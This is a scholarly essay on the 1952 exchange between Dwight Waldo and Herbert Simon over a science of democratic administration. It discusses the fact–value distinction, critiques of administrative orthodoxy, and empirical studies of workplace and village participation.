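# The 1952 Waldo–Simon exchange over a science of democratic administration

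## The two authors, their texts and the doctrine they both rejected

The Waldo–Simon exchange was a 1952 dispute between two American scholars of public administration, the study of how government agencies are organised and work. Dwight Waldo, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to attempts to build a science of administration that centred on efficiency and excluded political values. Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had published the most closely argued version of that project five years earlier. Both were still in their thirties. Simon won the Nobel Prize for economics in 1978 and Waldo became the best-known theorist of public administration, so later writers have returned to the dispute far more often than its length would suggest.

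The exchange began in the March 1952 issue of the *American Political Science Review* with Waldo's *Development of Theory of Democratic Administration* (Waldo 1952, volume 46, pages 81–103). Waldo sketched the history of administrative thought, reviewed several writers who wanted democracy inside the workplace and the government office, and asked how their theories might develop. One major obstacle, he wrote on page 97, was the belief that efficiency is neutral between values. In his view, a scholar who calls efficiency neutral and also makes it the central concept of a science commits himself to nihilism for as long as he follows his own advice. In a footnote naming Simon, Waldo denied that there is any realm of "factual decisions", meaning decisions supposedly made on facts alone, and remarked that Simon had made his outstanding contributions when he "worked free of the methodology he has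 asserted".

The replies by Simon, Drucker and Waldo (1952) appeared in June, sharing ten pages (494–503) under the heading *Development of Theory of Democratic Administration: Replies and Comments*. Simon complained that he could find no definitions of Waldo's key terms and no orderly statement of his premises, so he could not work out how Waldo had reached his conclusions. He blamed a “loose, literary, metaphorical style” that he thought most political theorists shared. He was also annoyed by the compliment that his own conclusions were good even though they did not follow from his premises. If that were so, he wrote, he deserved condemnation for it. Dubnick (2018) quotes these passages at length in *Demons, Spirits, and Elephants*. Peter Drucker, a management writer then at New York University, also replied. Waldo had criticised him in his last footnote for confining democracy to government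 and keeping it out of the firm. Waldo then answered both. He professed some embarrassment about his purple prose, but said it was relieved by finding some in Simon's. He also complained that positivists, among whom he counted Simon, admit that values are everywhere and then refuse to deal with them as values.

Dubnick is a partisan source. He calls his 1999 article polemical, and he wants public administration to become a social science, which is roughly what Simon hoped for. But he quotes both Waldo and Simon at enough length that readers can see what each objected to without relying on his judgement.

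### The orthodoxy

Waldo and Simon both rejected the doctrine that American professors of administration had taught for a generation, which scholars of the field call the orthodoxy. It was based on the politics–administration dichotomy, the idea that elected politicians set policy and officials carry it out as a separate, technical task. Building on this idea, its proponents favored hierarchy and central authority, and judged administration by its efficiency.

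Waldo gave a history of the orthodoxy in the first half of his essay, which a Brazilian civil-service journal published in translation in 1953 as *Desenvolvimento da teoria de administração democrática*. By his account, it began as a reform movement. In the decades after the Civil War, the founders of the field faced a government that was disorganised, amateurish and often dishonest. They believed in democracy and did not want to blame it for these faults, so they blamed the form of it associated with President Andrew Jackson, which moved power downward and outward to county courts, independent school districts and elected judges. They wanted to concentrate power again and hold those who had it accountable.

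Woodrow Wilson gave the best-known statement of that remedy in *The Study of Administration* (1887), as a young academic about 25 years before his presidency. As Waldo reports it, Wilson argued that citizens can govern themselves without having a hand in everything, just as a householder can keep house well without cooking the dinner. In Wilson's view, power is safe as long as someone is responsible for it, but if many people each hold a small share, nobody can see who is responsible, and so nobody is. Wilson also called administration “a field of business”. Kent State University's *Woodrow Wilson* summarises the other half of his argument as saying that government sets policy on matters “great and universal”, while administration deals with the state's activity in “individual and small things”. Public opinion should bear on the making of policy, but does harm when it bears on its execution.

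The argument depends heavily on the dichotomy. If officials only carry out what elected politicians have decided, then citizens lose no say when an agency runs on orders from the top, and the only remaining question is whether the agency does its job well. But if officials make policy as they work, by choosing whose complaint to investigate first or how strictly to read a rule, then officials in a strict hierarchy are settling political questions where voters cannot see them do it.

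Frank Goodnow's *Politics and Administration* (1900) gave the doctrine further support. Goodnow favoured separate and centralised functions, though Waldo thought that readers who found a strict dichotomy in the book had misread it. Later scholars were less careful than the founders. They treated democracy as outside their professional business, and often as a hindrance to efficiency. They borrowed freely from foreign governments, armies and, above all, American companies. By the start of the First World War the synthesis was complete. According to a maxim of the time, people had to accept autocracy during working hours in order to have democracy after them.

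Waldo thought the doctrine disloyal to the democratic ideal because it made that ideal irrelevant for half of a person's waking life. But he allowed that American business had not served democracy badly compared with the real alternatives, and that it would be rash to call centralisation wholly mistaken when the country's institutions plainly had to change.

In the 1930s the doctrine came to include a set of "principles of administration". The standard collection was *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937), which Luther Gulick edited with Lyndall Urwick. Gulick's contribution, "Notes on the Theory of Organization", became Simon's main target. Simon picked out four principles. An agency should divide its work among specialists. Each worker should answer to one superior (unity of command). A superior should have only a few direct subordinates (span of control). And the agency should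 group its work by purpose, process, clientele or place.

By this time the orthodoxy already had critics. Waldo traced the revolt to a 1922 article by Francis W. Coker on the “dogmas” of administrative reform, and thought it reached its height in the late 1930s, when Charles S. Hyneman wrote about reorganisation as an adventure in theology. Many academics then worked in government during the war and, as Dubnick describes it, returned ready to question what they had taught. Waldo himself spent part of the war at the Office of Price Administration, where he set funeral prices for the whole country, according to the Maxwell School's *Putting the Purpose in P.A.* (2001). Setting those prices arguably involved making policy as well as carrying it out.

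### Simon's attack: the principles as bad science

Simon published first. *The Proverbs of Administration* (Simon, 1946) appeared in the winter 1946 issue of the *Public Administration Review*, when he was an associate professor at the Illinois Institute of Technology. It begins with folk sayings that contradict each other, such as "Look before you leap!" and "He who hesitates is lost." Anyone can find a proverb to justify what he has already done, but proverbs are a poor guide to deciding what to do. Simon argued that the principles of administration have the same defect.

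Simon's clearest pair of conflicting principles is unity of command and specialisation. Gulick had warned that a worker who takes orders from several superiors will be “confused, inefficient, and irresponsible” (quoted in Georgiou 2013, *A Blast at the Past*), so each worker should have only one. Specialisation is supposed to make an agency more efficient by putting each matter in the hands of people who know it. Suppose a clerk keeps the accounts of a public hospital and her superior is a doctor. If only the doctor may give her orders, the accounting experts in the finance office cannot tell her how to keep the books. If the finance office may also give her orders, she has two superiors. Each arrangement follows one principle and violates the other, so an administrator who accepts both principles still has no way to choose between the arrangements.

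Simon found the principle of specialisation unhelpful even by itself. EBSCO's *Simon Publishes Administrative Behavior* gives the example of a manager who has to provide nursing across a region. She could assign each nurse all the patients in one district, or all the patients in the region with one disease. Both schemes are specialisation, the first by place and the second by function, so the principle cannot help her choose between them.

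The article made Simon's name as a critic of the principles, and for decades scholars repeated that he had discredited them. Georgiou thinks Simon did not deserve this praise. He points out that Gulick's rule concerns the commands a worker receives and does not restrict the advice and information a superior may use before giving one. Simon's complaint that a single channel of authority deprives decisions of expertise therefore does not apply to the rule. In the text Simon was attacking, Gulick had also already answered his question whether *any* increase in specialisation raises efficiency. Gulick wrote that an agency should not divide work further than the volume of work, the available technology and the customs of the trade allow.

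This is a persuasive reading of Gulick. In the hospital, the finance office can write to the doctor and the doctor can instruct the clerk, which satisfies both principles. But the principles conflict when the doctor and the finance office disagree about the books. Unity of command then gives the doctor the final decision, while specialisation is a reason not to. Hammond, who had defended Gulick against Simon in 1990 and whom Georgiou discusses at length, agreed that the two principles conflict. Simon's remaining criticism is more modest than its reputation suggests. The principles identify considerations that matter but include no method for weighing them against each other. Research had to supply that method, and Simon thought nobody had done it.

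Simon set out what a science of administration should look like in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), which grew from the dissertation he had begun at the University of Chicago before the war. The book treats administration as a matter of decisions, each of which rests partly on factual premises and partly on value premises. Dubnick writes that Simon wanted to save the science of administration from bad science. Simon's model was economics, where one branch of theory describes how people behave in markets and another states which conduct will bring a business the most profit. An administrative science could likewise describe how people in organisations behave and tell an administrator how to reach a given result. Simon recalled that the book had good reviews but caused no sensation, and that he was disappointed that no reviewer saw it as revolutionary.

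### Waldo's attack: the principles as political theory

Waldo's *The Administrative State* came out in 1948, a year after Simon's *Administrative Behavior*. Waldo had reworked it from his doctoral dissertation at Yale. He argued that American writing on public administration contained a political theory, as the subtitle, *A Study of the Political Theory of American Public Administration*, suggests, although most of the writers he studied thought they were giving technical advice.

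Waldo's claim is easiest to see in the case of centralisation. A reformer who recommends that all bureau chiefs report to a single executive is discussing organisation, but he is also taking a side in an old political argument. Jackson's followers believed that scattered power protects the people from their rulers, while Wilson thought it made it harder for the people to see what their rulers were doing. Facts about how government works bear on that argument, but they don't settle whom to trust with power, because the two sides also differ over what they want from government and what they most fear. George Frederickson, a colleague of Waldo's quoted by the Maxwell School, likewise said that most administrative policies and procedures contain political assumptions and preferences. Waldo wanted scholars to state those assumptions openly so that others could dispute them.

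The book also doubted that a general science of administration was possible. Waldo was responding to Edwin Stene, who had proposed in 1940 that the field needed a rational theory before its empirical studies could mean much. Waldo replied that the study of administration is "at its heart normative", meaning concerned with what people ought to do, and that laws modeled on physics do not fit creatures who have purposes. Simon had cited Stene as a predecessor in the opening of *Administrative Behavior*, so the objection applied indirectly to him too. Waldo did not direct it at Simon by name in the journal until 1952.

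Simon's and Waldo's objections to the doctrine would call for different remedies. If careful measurement had shown in many agencies that unity of command gets more work done, Simon would have had much of what he asked for, a principle supported by evidence. Waldo would still have wanted to know what work the agencies were doing, who had chosen it, and how obeying a single chief affected the people who worked there.

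### Facts, values and two teachers

The two men had also learned different philosophies of science. Simon started from logical positivism, which came out of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in Vienna between the wars. Positivists held that a statement can be true or false only if it is a matter of logic, like “no bachelor is married”, or if observation can test it. “The library closes at six on Saturdays” is a factual statement because anyone can go and check. “The library ought to stay open later on Saturdays” is a value statement. Counting the people who arrive after six would show how many of them later hours might serve, but not whether serving them justifies having a librarian work that evening. Positivists held that this last judgement is neither true nor false, and so does not belong in a science.

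At Chicago Simon attended the logic courses of Rudolf Carnap, by then perhaps the most visible member of the Circle. Dubnick reads Simon's autobiography as tracing the dissertation, and so the book, back to Carnap's teaching. In the last chapter of *Administrative Behavior*, Simon follows Carnap in holding that science is concerned with sentences only so far as they can be verified. But he did not follow Carnap in everything. He had also learned from Charles Merriam's school of political scientists at Chicago, who wanted empirical methods and were New Deal reformers as well. In 1993 he recalled that they had tried to keep their scientific work apart from their views as citizens, and he still recommended doing so. He left values out of the science but did not think them unimportant. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) observes that the original text of *Administrative Behavior*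 credits the distinction between facts and values to logical positivism, while Simon's later commentary puts it in more general terms. He seems to have thought the distinction could survive without logical positivism.

Waldo's teacher at Yale was the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop, and Waldo later called it good luck that Northrop was there. Northrop did not oppose science, but he rejected the popular picture of it as a collection of facts without theory. He also denied that a researcher can apply the methods of physics to human affairs while ignoring the culture in which people act. Waldo adopted both points. The point about theory counted against the older orthodoxy, which held that enough surveys of government offices would add up to a science. It has little force against Simon, who complained that the field had too little theory. Waldo's case against Simon therefore had to rest on Northrop's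 point about culture, and on the claim that facts and values are inseparable when an administrator acts, even though a logician can separate them on paper.

Waldo admitted in the 1984 edition of *The Administrative State* that he had not been well informed about logical positivism in the 1940s. He had written about positivism as a general temper of modern thought and stood by that treatment, but he conceded that knowing the philosophical movement better would have improved the book. By 1952, Simon's version of logical positivism was available to him.

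The two critics rejected the same doctrine but wanted different things in its place. Simon wanted propositions about administrative behaviour that evidence could confirm or refute, with the choice of ends left to whoever had the right to make it. Waldo wanted a theory of good administration, which for an American meant democratic administration, and he expected it to come from open argument about values as well as from research. In his 1952 essay, Waldo listed the changes that had prepared the way for democratic theory: scholars had given up the politics–administration dichotomy, were retreating from centralisation and hierarchy, and were growing more critical of efficiency as the field's central idea. He noted *Administrative Behavior* as an exception to the last of these. Simon had helped to discredit the principles but had kept efficiency, the standard they were meant to serve, as a criterion.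 Waldo thought that standard was part of the doctrine and should be abandoned with it.

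## What Waldo meant by democratic administration, and how it can be tested

Waldo wanted a theory of democratic administration to replace a science built around efficiency. He meant that an agency's own structure and methods should be held to democratic values, as should the politicians who direct it. How much this requires of an agency depends on what democracy is, a question Waldo took up first.

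### Democracy as an ethic

Waldo wrote that scholars of political institutions read the word "democracy" either strictly or broadly. His example of a strict reader was the political scientist E. M. Sait, who defined democracy as the set of institutions, such as representative assemblies, that people had associated with the word in the past. Waldo granted that the strict reading makes terms more precise and is useful in legal argument. But he chose the broad reading, which treats democracy as fundamentally a set of values, mainly liberty, equality and fraternity. He argued that without these values, elected assemblies, universal suffrage and independent courts would have no meaning.

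The choice of definition matters because Sait's strict one hardly applies to most workplaces. A hospital's accounts office has no assembly, so under his definition there is little sense in asking whether the office is democratic. The broad definition makes the question meaningful, because the people in the office can be more or less free and more or less equal.

In his first footnote, Waldo suggested that the core of this ethic is Immanuel Kant's imperative to treat all persons as ends and not as means. Kant's own formula forbids using a person *merely* as a means, and Waldo's version should include that word. Every hospital, for example, uses its accounts clerk as a means of keeping accounts. On Kant's view, the hospital wrongs her only if it treats her merely as a means and ignores her own purposes.

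By this standard American business had started badly. In the large companies of the late nineteenth century, employers treated workers as means to an end in every matter of importance. Some owners were generous, but Waldo saw their generosity as a favour from above, which recognised no right or moral claim of the workers. He thought this paternalism had become gentler over the next fifty years, and he gave much of the credit to the Hawthorne experiments, studies at a Western Electric plant near Chicago that persuaded management writers to take an interest in the worker as a whole person. Elton Mayo, the Harvard researcher most closely linked with the experiments, cared sincerely about workers. Yet when Waldo read him he kept picturing a perfectly run dairy farm, where contented cows eat vitaminised food to the sound of Viennese waltzes. The cows are well treated but have no say, and Waldo's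 point is that an employer can likewise treat workers very well without running the company democratically at all.

One objection to a broad definition is that anyone can claim to satisfy it, as the communist states did in 1952 when they said that theirs was the "real" democracy. Waldo answered in the same footnote that people need a common standard to settle which of two institutions is really democratic, and that they can find one only in some value. They may fail to agree on a standard, but they cannot test democracy empirically until they do. He added that a strict definition does not help. Austin Ranney and Willmoore Kendall had recently concluded that, by general agreement, democracy means political equality, government that responds to the common will, and majority rule. Waldo replied that these ideas are also broad and indefinite, and that the communists claimed all three.

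The reply succeeds against Ranney and Kendall but is less successful against Sait. An observer can check whether a country holds elections in which opponents of the government may stand and win, and a one-party state fails that check whatever it claims about the common will. A strict definition therefore gives a somewhat firmer test of democracy. But it can't explain why such elections are worth having or what is missing from the dairy farm, which were the questions Waldo cared about.

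Waldo's complaint about the orthodoxy follows from his definition. If democracy is a way of treating people, it still applies at work. He also wrote that some of the inertia and confusion he saw in the United States of his day was the inevitable result of telling people for so long that their professed ideal had no bearing on half their waking hours. He offered no evidence for this, but a researcher could gather relevant evidence by comparing how much people who have a say at work and similar people who have none take part in public life.

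Waldo deliberately did not distinguish between democracy among an agency's staff and democracy in its dealings with the public. Some of the writers he discussed wanted the first, others wanted the second, and a few wanted both, so he treated the two together. But they can conflict. Suppose the staff of a public library vote to go on closing at six on Saturdays, while most borrowers would like it to stay open later. The vote gives the staff a say in their working lives but leaves the borrowers with a worse service. Both groups are ends in themselves, and the definition provides no way to decide whose wishes should prevail.

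### What Waldo took from other writers

Waldo presented the theories he reviewed as building materials and did not claim that applying any of them would achieve democracy. He found the most radical thinking about public agencies in the work of David M. Levitan and J. Donald Kingsley.

Levitan attacked the ideal of the neutral official. He agreed that civil servants should keep out of party politics and loyally carry out the policies of whichever party holds power. But officials at every level make policy as they work, so he wanted the government to educate all of them in the meaning of democracy and the dignity of the citizen, so that they would make their decisions in democracy's interest. Waldo reported the proposal without objecting to it. This education could conflict with the loyalty Levitan also expected, because an official who has learned to judge decisions by democratic values may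 one day judge that the elected government's policy fails to meet them.

Kingsley argued that a technical science of administration, a science of means, is possible only in a stable society whose main political forces share an ideology and a scale of values. In any other society, he thought, recommending a method means taking a side. He supported this with a study of the British civil service, and he described public administration itself as part of middle-class ideology. Waldo noted that the foundation of Kingsley's argument was Marxist or nearly so. He thought readers could accept what Kingsley said about means and ends without accepting the rest, and that the survival of democracy depended on their doing so.

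Horace S. Fries reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, in work meant to refute the Marxist element in James Burnham's prediction that managers would become the new ruling class. Fries was a follower of the philosopher John Dewey and believed that scientific method and democratic method belong together. He held that science aims more to control concrete changes than to predict them, and that it corrects itself by experiment. An agency could work the same way. The people affected by a plan would help try it out, observe the results and revise it, generally aiming to resolve conflicts of interest with as little loss and as much satisfaction as possible. Citizens would then be participants in the research as well as its subjects. This method also depends on participants being able to recognise a satisfactory result, which is easier if they share the same goals from the start.

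Ordway Tead and Mary Parker Follett wrote about administration in general, and had more influence on business than on government. Tead insisted that self-government and good government are aspects of the same thing. He set aside voting and similar devices, and found democracy wherever people share power, knowledge, respect and responsibility for reaching their aims. Waldo admired Tead's fervour and practical experience but thought he avoided the central problems. He complained that Tead repeatedly made the kind of statement that is "at best a half-truth". His example was Tead's account of democratic leadership as the ability to influence people to act in ways they come to see as good for them, which also describes what the rulers do in George Orwell's *1984*.

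Follett, who had worked in Boston's community centres, built her theory on the small group. In *The New State* (1918) she condemned parties, referendums and even universal suffrage as clumsy machinery at best. She thought real democracy meant forming common purposes in groups, which would combine into larger groups until they included the whole world. When she turned to management, she added what she called the law of the situation, which held that if everyone in a dispute studies the facts together in the right spirit, they will see what to do and nobody will have to impose an answer.

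When the hospital doctor and the finance office disagree about how the clerk should keep the books, Follett would have them look together at which records the hospital needs and how long each takes to prepare. That may well end the disagreement if one of them was misinformed. But if the finance office wants to cut spending and the doctor wants to protect a ward, both may accept every fact and still disagree. Waldo saw a "curious, Quakerish" quality in Follett's confidence that agreement would emerge, and thought she perhaps put too much weight on avoiding conflict. He was also uneasy about the idea, prominent in fascist ideology, that people find their real selves in group action. He quoted with approval Reinhard Bendix and Lloyd Fisher's remark, made in criticism of Mayo, that political conflict may be a necessary condition of a free society.

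### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The best-known theory of democratic administration at the time came from David Lilienthal, a director and later chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Congress had created this federal corporation in 1933 to build dams, control floods and produce electricity in one of the poorest regions of the country. Lilienthal accepted big government as desirable or at least unavoidable. He wanted the advantages of a strong central government without remote, top-heavy administration from the capital. He therefore favored giving authority to officials in the region and involving local citizens' groups, which would state their interests and help make and carry out the decisions that affected them.

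The sociologist Philip Selznick studied how this worked in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Waldo summarised his findings in the second half of his essay, which Portuguese readers did not get until 2012. Selznick argued that the TVA's leaders had, knowingly or not, struck a bargain with the region's existing centres of power. Local leaders supported the electricity programme, and in return the TVA accepted the rest of the southern economic order, including its relations of race and class. Bringing local organisations into the TVA's structure made the bargain permanent, and Lilienthal described the resulting arrangement as democracy.

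Waldo thought the evidence clearly supported Selznick and that Lilienthal's theory needed critical reassessment, though some of its useful ideas could probably be saved. Some experiments in what was called democratic administration looked to him like cover for selfishness, and he wrote that "Democracy is not forwarded by delegating to foxes all decisions about chickens." He therefore wanted studies like Selznick's of every such experiment.

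Participation was the common element in most of the theories Waldo had reviewed, and the TVA had a good deal of it, but the participants were not equal. A black tenant farmer and a white landowner could both belong to "the local community", but only the landowner had organisations that the TVA needed to win over. Selznick's study therefore counts against any test of democratic administration that measures only how many groups took part, but not against Waldo's own definition, which requires equality and so gives him grounds to call the TVA's arrangement undemocratic.

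### Whether large organisations must be hierarchies

Waldo attacked the idea that efficiency is neutral, but he thought the greatest obstacle to his theory was probably a body of authoritarian ideas about human organisation. Some of these ideas came from business and rested on property rights, and others came from political theories of sovereignty. The most serious challenge came from sociology, where authority and hierarchy seemed to be features of every social group.

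Max Weber described bureaucracy as an organisation with a hierarchy, a division of labour and professional staff, and judged it technically superior to its rivals. Waldo asked whether this was a timeless fact or the view of a man writing in imperial Germany. He suspected that Weber had made the common mistake of treating his own period as the final stage of history. Roberto Michels went further, proposing an "iron law" that even socialist and democratic organisations drift towards rule by a few. Waldo thought Michels had subordinated everything to proving one point. He said a scholar equally devoted to the opposite point could collect evidence for an iron law of anarchy, since no hierarchy ever holds together as tightly as its designers intend. He advised democratic theorists to respond to such evidence with evidence of their own.

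These replies show that Weber and Michels had not proved hierarchy inevitable. They don't show that a large democratic organisation can work. For that, Waldo relied on a more general belief, that in much of human life the history people experience results from the ideals they pursue. He thought claims about human organisation are not simply true or false, because people make them true by accepting them. This belief has some merit. If managers believe that workers cannot run anything, they will give them nothing to run, and the workers will never show that they can. But the belief also makes the theory hard to refute, since its defenders can blame any failure on people who did not yet accept the theory. Waldo can't consistently ask for evidence against Michels and fall back on this belief whenever evidence goes against him.

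The most concrete alternative Waldo could offer came from the unpublished work of William Brownrigg, a management consultant who sought cooperation and efficiency rather than democracy. Brownrigg divided every human enterprise into decision, administration and use. He argued that in a large enterprise no line separates the managers from the managed, because everyone decides, administers and uses in different matters and to different degrees. A nurse carries out a doctor's instructions, but she also decides how to organise her round and uses the records that the clerk keeps. Waldo hoped this idea might loosen the habit of seeing all work as orders from superior to subordinate. In his more optimistic moments he imagined a "post-bureaucratic" society that would still have authority and a good deal of conflict, but in which everyone would lead at some times and follow at others, under rules known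 to all.

### Drucker and democracy in the firm

Such a society would rest on the axiom that only democracy can make authority legitimate in a democratic society. Waldo admitted that Americans accepted this in public life, at least in theory, but hardly recognised it in economic life. His last footnote presented Drucker as a perceptive writer who had stopped short of the axiom. In *The New Society* (1950), Drucker had asked what could justify the power of large industrial companies now that property rights alone no longer did. Shareholders still owned these companies but had little influence over them, so the managers' power seemed to come only from themselves.

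Waldo thought Drucker had stated a central problem correctly but given the traditional answer, which kept democracy out of the firm. In that answer, management had to keep its integrity, and employees could at most share in running the services provided for them. A footnote in the June exchange with Waldo cites *The New Society* again, and the position at issue was the one in that book. According to *On Leadership, Legitimate Power, and Influence*, a later account of Drucker's thought, he held that managers get their legitimacy from economic performance, which is what a business contributes to society. He also saw a company as a community, but thought managers would be abusing their power if they claimed that its main purpose was to benefit employees.

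Drucker and Waldo agreed that managers hold real power over people and that ownership alone does not justify it, but they disagreed about what would. Drucker's answer explains what managers are for, but not who may appoint or remove them, or who decides whether they have performed well enough. Few people would let a government cancel elections because the economy had grown, so Drucker needs to explain why a company is different. The most promising reason is that an employee can leave a company far more easily than a citizen can leave a country. That reason is stronger in a city with many employers than in a town with one mill.

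Waldo's argument also has a gap. Even if only democracy can make authority legitimate, a manager's authority might already have a democratic source, because an elected legislature passes the laws under which companies exist and managers give orders. To conclude that employees should share in management, Waldo needs the further premise that people who live under an authority must take part in it directly, and Drucker denied this. Waldo's own foxes give Drucker some support. If the workers at an electricity company controlled its prices, they could raise their wages at the expense of every household in the region, and the households would have no vote. Anyone who argues for democracy in the firm therefore has to specify which people should have a say in it.

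Waldo did not expect quick results. He conceded that where private property is the rule, some people control others to a large extent, and that no invention in democratic theory would soon change that. He added that abolishing private property would not stop the few from controlling the many either.

### Testing participation

In the footnote where he defined democracy, Waldo also said that researchers should now test some of the theories he reviewed. He had no objection to their using "operational" definitions, which replace an abstract idea with a procedure for measuring it, but they had to remember that a test presupposes agreement on a value. In a later footnote he pointed to an article by Robert Tannenbaum and Fred Massarik for hints on how experiments might support the theory, though he noted that they cared about participation only "as a managerial device".

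Lester Coch, the personnel manager of a pyjama factory in Virginia, and the psychologist John R. P. French had already published a well-known experiment of this kind in *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948). The factory paid by the piece, and its standard rate was sixty units an hour. It often had to alter workers' jobs, and after each change output fell, grievances rose and many workers quit. Coch and French compared four groups whose jobs were about to change slightly. They tried to match the groups for earlier output, the size of the change and how close-knit the members felt.

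| Group | Part in the change | Output after the change | Quit within 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 pressers | None; managers announced it and explained why | Stayed near 50 units an hour | 17 per cent |
| 13 folders | Elected representatives helped to design the new job and set its piece rate | 61 units an hour after two weeks | None |
| Two groups of examiners, 8 and 7 | Every member helped with the design and the rate | Rose to about 14 per cent above the old level | None |

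About ten weeks later, Coch and French moved the 13 remaining pressers to another new job and this time let all of them take part. Their output recovered quickly and nobody quit in the weeks that followed. This is the study's most persuasive result, because the same people behaved differently under a different procedure.

The evidence is still thin. The study covered only four groups and 46 workers, the groups did different jobs, and the 17 per cent represents three resignations. Carleton Bartlem and Edwin Locke, who reassessed the study in 1981, argued that the groups differed in more than participation. The participating workers also had fuller explanations and more reason to trust that the new piece rates were fair, and either could have raised output without any share in decisions. French ran a similar experiment in a Norwegian footwear factory with Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås, published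 in 1960, and found that participation made no difference to output. The pyjama factory shows that participation can go together with higher output, which refutes the claim that it must always lower output but does not establish a general rule.

Benjamin Olken's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) comes closer to public administration and has a stronger design. Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages in a government development programme to choose local works, such as roads or water supplies, either by plebiscite, in which villagers voted directly, or at the programme's usual meeting of village representatives. Because assignment was random, the two groups of villages are unlikely to have differed much beforehand. Villagers who had held plebiscites were much more satisfied with the programme. They also knew more about the chosen project, expected more benefit from it and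 were more willing to contribute to it. The projects were largely the same under both procedures, although there was some evidence that, under plebiscites, the projects women proposed were located in poorer parts of the village.

In a larger experiment than Olken's, Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov (2017) compared secret-ballot referendums with consultation meetings in 250 Afghan villages that were choosing development projects. They found that local elites had more influence over the choice when the village decided at a meeting, which Olken's experiment could not show clearly. An open meeting is a poor safeguard against elite control when the landlord can see who disagrees with him. The result is close to Selznick's complaint about the TVA, and it suggests that the form of participation does much to determine whom it serves.

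Experiments like these can settle a substantial part of Waldo's programme. They can show whether a given kind of participation raises or lowers output, whether it leaves people more satisfied, and whether a powerful minority gets its way. With more time and money, researchers could also test his claim that autocracy at work weakens democracy outside it. His idea of a post-bureaucratic society is much harder to test, because a whole culture would have to change, and no experiment with a few dozen pyjama-factory workers or a few hundred villages bears on that directly.

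Other parts of the programme cannot be measured without first judging what democratic administration means. In the pyjama factory, managers had already decided that the jobs would change, and the workers helped to decide how. The experiment was a success if democratic administration means that workers accept change readily and produce more, but it hardly tried the idea if the term means that workers share in deciding what the factory does. Tead's definition of leadership, which reminded Waldo of *1984*, fits the factory well, because the managers influenced workers to do something that the workers came to regard as good for them.

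Olken's result can also be judged in two ways. Someone who judges a procedure by the roads and wells it produces will see little difference between a plebiscite and a meeting. Someone who thinks people are entitled to a say in decisions about their own village would have reason to prefer the plebiscite even if satisfaction had not risen. The rise in satisfaction could also be troubling, since the projects were almost the same. The villagers may have been right to value the vote for its own sake, or the vote may have made them content with whatever they were going to get. The survey can't show which reading is right, because the readings differ over what the villagers were owed.

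## Whether any decision can be purely factual

In Simon's terms, how satisfied Olken's villagers felt is a question of fact, and what they were owed is a question of value. He thought that every administrative decision involves both kinds of question, and that a science of administration could help only with the factual ones. Waldo objected that no decision is free of values. These two claims are compatible, so it is not obvious where the two men actually disagreed.

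### Simon's two kinds of premise

Later editions of Simon's *Administrative Behavior* keep the 1947 text and add commentaries, as *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* explains. The opening chapter of the fourth edition (1997) therefore still contains the scheme that Waldo attacked.

For Simon, a decision is any selection of one action from all those physically open to a person. He used "choice" and "decision" interchangeably and did not require either to be deliberate, so a typist who strikes a key by reflex has decided to strike it. Most decisions in an organisation serve a purpose, and that purpose usually serves another. A man tenses his leg to take a step, takes the step to reach a mailbox, and goes to the mailbox to post a letter to tell somebody something. If he keeps asking what each purpose is for, he eventually comes to something he wants for its own sake.

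Jesper Simonsen, in an introduction to the book, quotes Simon's shortest definition of the two elements in such decisions. "Value" covers statements about what ought to be, "however certain", and "fact" covers statements about what is, however conjectural. A factual premise may therefore be a guess, as long as it can be true or false. Simon's example is a park foreman who can have his crew cut grass, plant, repair roads or clear up. If he has them cut the grass, he may be relying on the factual premise that it will be too long to play on by Saturday, and on the value premise that children should have somewhere to play. Anyone can check the first with a ruler. A poll could find out how many people agree with the second, but the result would be another fact, and the foreman would still need a reason to do what most people want.

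In his third chapter, Simon asked what it means to call a decision correct. His example was the statement in an army field manual that surprise is essential to a successful attack. The statement combines an order to attack successfully with a claim that attacks succeed only when they surprise the enemy. Military historians can test only the claim, not the order, against past battles. Simon concluded that a decision is correct only relative to given ends. Attacking a town before dawn may be right for a commander who wants to take it quickly but wrong for one who mainly wants to spare its residents. Strictly speaking, the historian evaluates the factual relation between the attack and its aim, not the decision itself.

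An expert can say "if you want the town, attack before dawn" and be right or wrong without recommending anything, because the listener may not want the town. Economists of the time made the same distinction. Charles Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes Paul Samuelson's 1947 statement that economic analysis may legitimately examine the consequences of value judgements whether or not the theorist shares them.

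Simon thought that the problems administrators face mix facts and values. His main illustration is a city that wants to open a new street. The city has to choose a design, fit the street into its master plan, find the money, decide whether to hire a contractor, and allow for later work such as trenches for pipes. According to Simon, each of these questions combines factual and value elements. Engineers can estimate how smooth each type of pavement is, how long it lasts and what it costs, but those estimates do not settle how much the city should spend to prevent an accident or how it should divide the bill among taxpayers. Simon claimed only "a partial separation" of the two elements, which the city can make by distinguishing the purposes of the street from the procedures for building it.

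A single objective can rest on both a value judgment and a factual claim. A city council may tell the police to catch criminals partly because it thinks offenders deserve punishment and partly because arrests protect other citizens. If research showed that arrests did nothing to reduce burglary, people who cared only about protection would want the police to try something else, while people who cared about punishment would still want the arrests.

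Simon kept this scheme for the rest of his career. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he wrote that reasoning about a choice can begin only after someone supplies a set of "should's" and a set of "is's". Spender (2024) uses the passage as an epigraph in *Simon and Knight*.

### The argument of footnote 40

Waldo put his case against "factual decisions" in footnote 40 of the March essay, in two short clauses. Written out as premises and conclusions, the argument is:

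1. To decide is to choose between alternatives.
2. To choose between alternatives is to introduce values.
3. So every decision introduces values.
4. So no realm of factual decisions excludes values.

The conclusions follow from the premises. Simon could hardly dispute the first premise, which is his own definition of a decision. The second is slightly doubtful because someone with no preference between two alternatives may toss a coin, though she has still judged that either would do and that the difference isn't worth more of her time. The premise holds in official business. If a library stays open late on Saturdays when it could have closed at six, someone wanted something that the later hours would bring.

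Simon can also accept the conclusions. He divided the premises of decisions into two kinds, but his scheme does not require that any decision rest on factual premises alone. It supports Waldo's conclusion more directly than Waldo's own argument does. Simon held that no collection of facts can establish what anyone ought to do, and it follows that every decision needs at least one value premise. Waldo conceded in the footnote that the "weight of authority" was against him and went on to name Simon as the authority, but Simon was on his side on this point.

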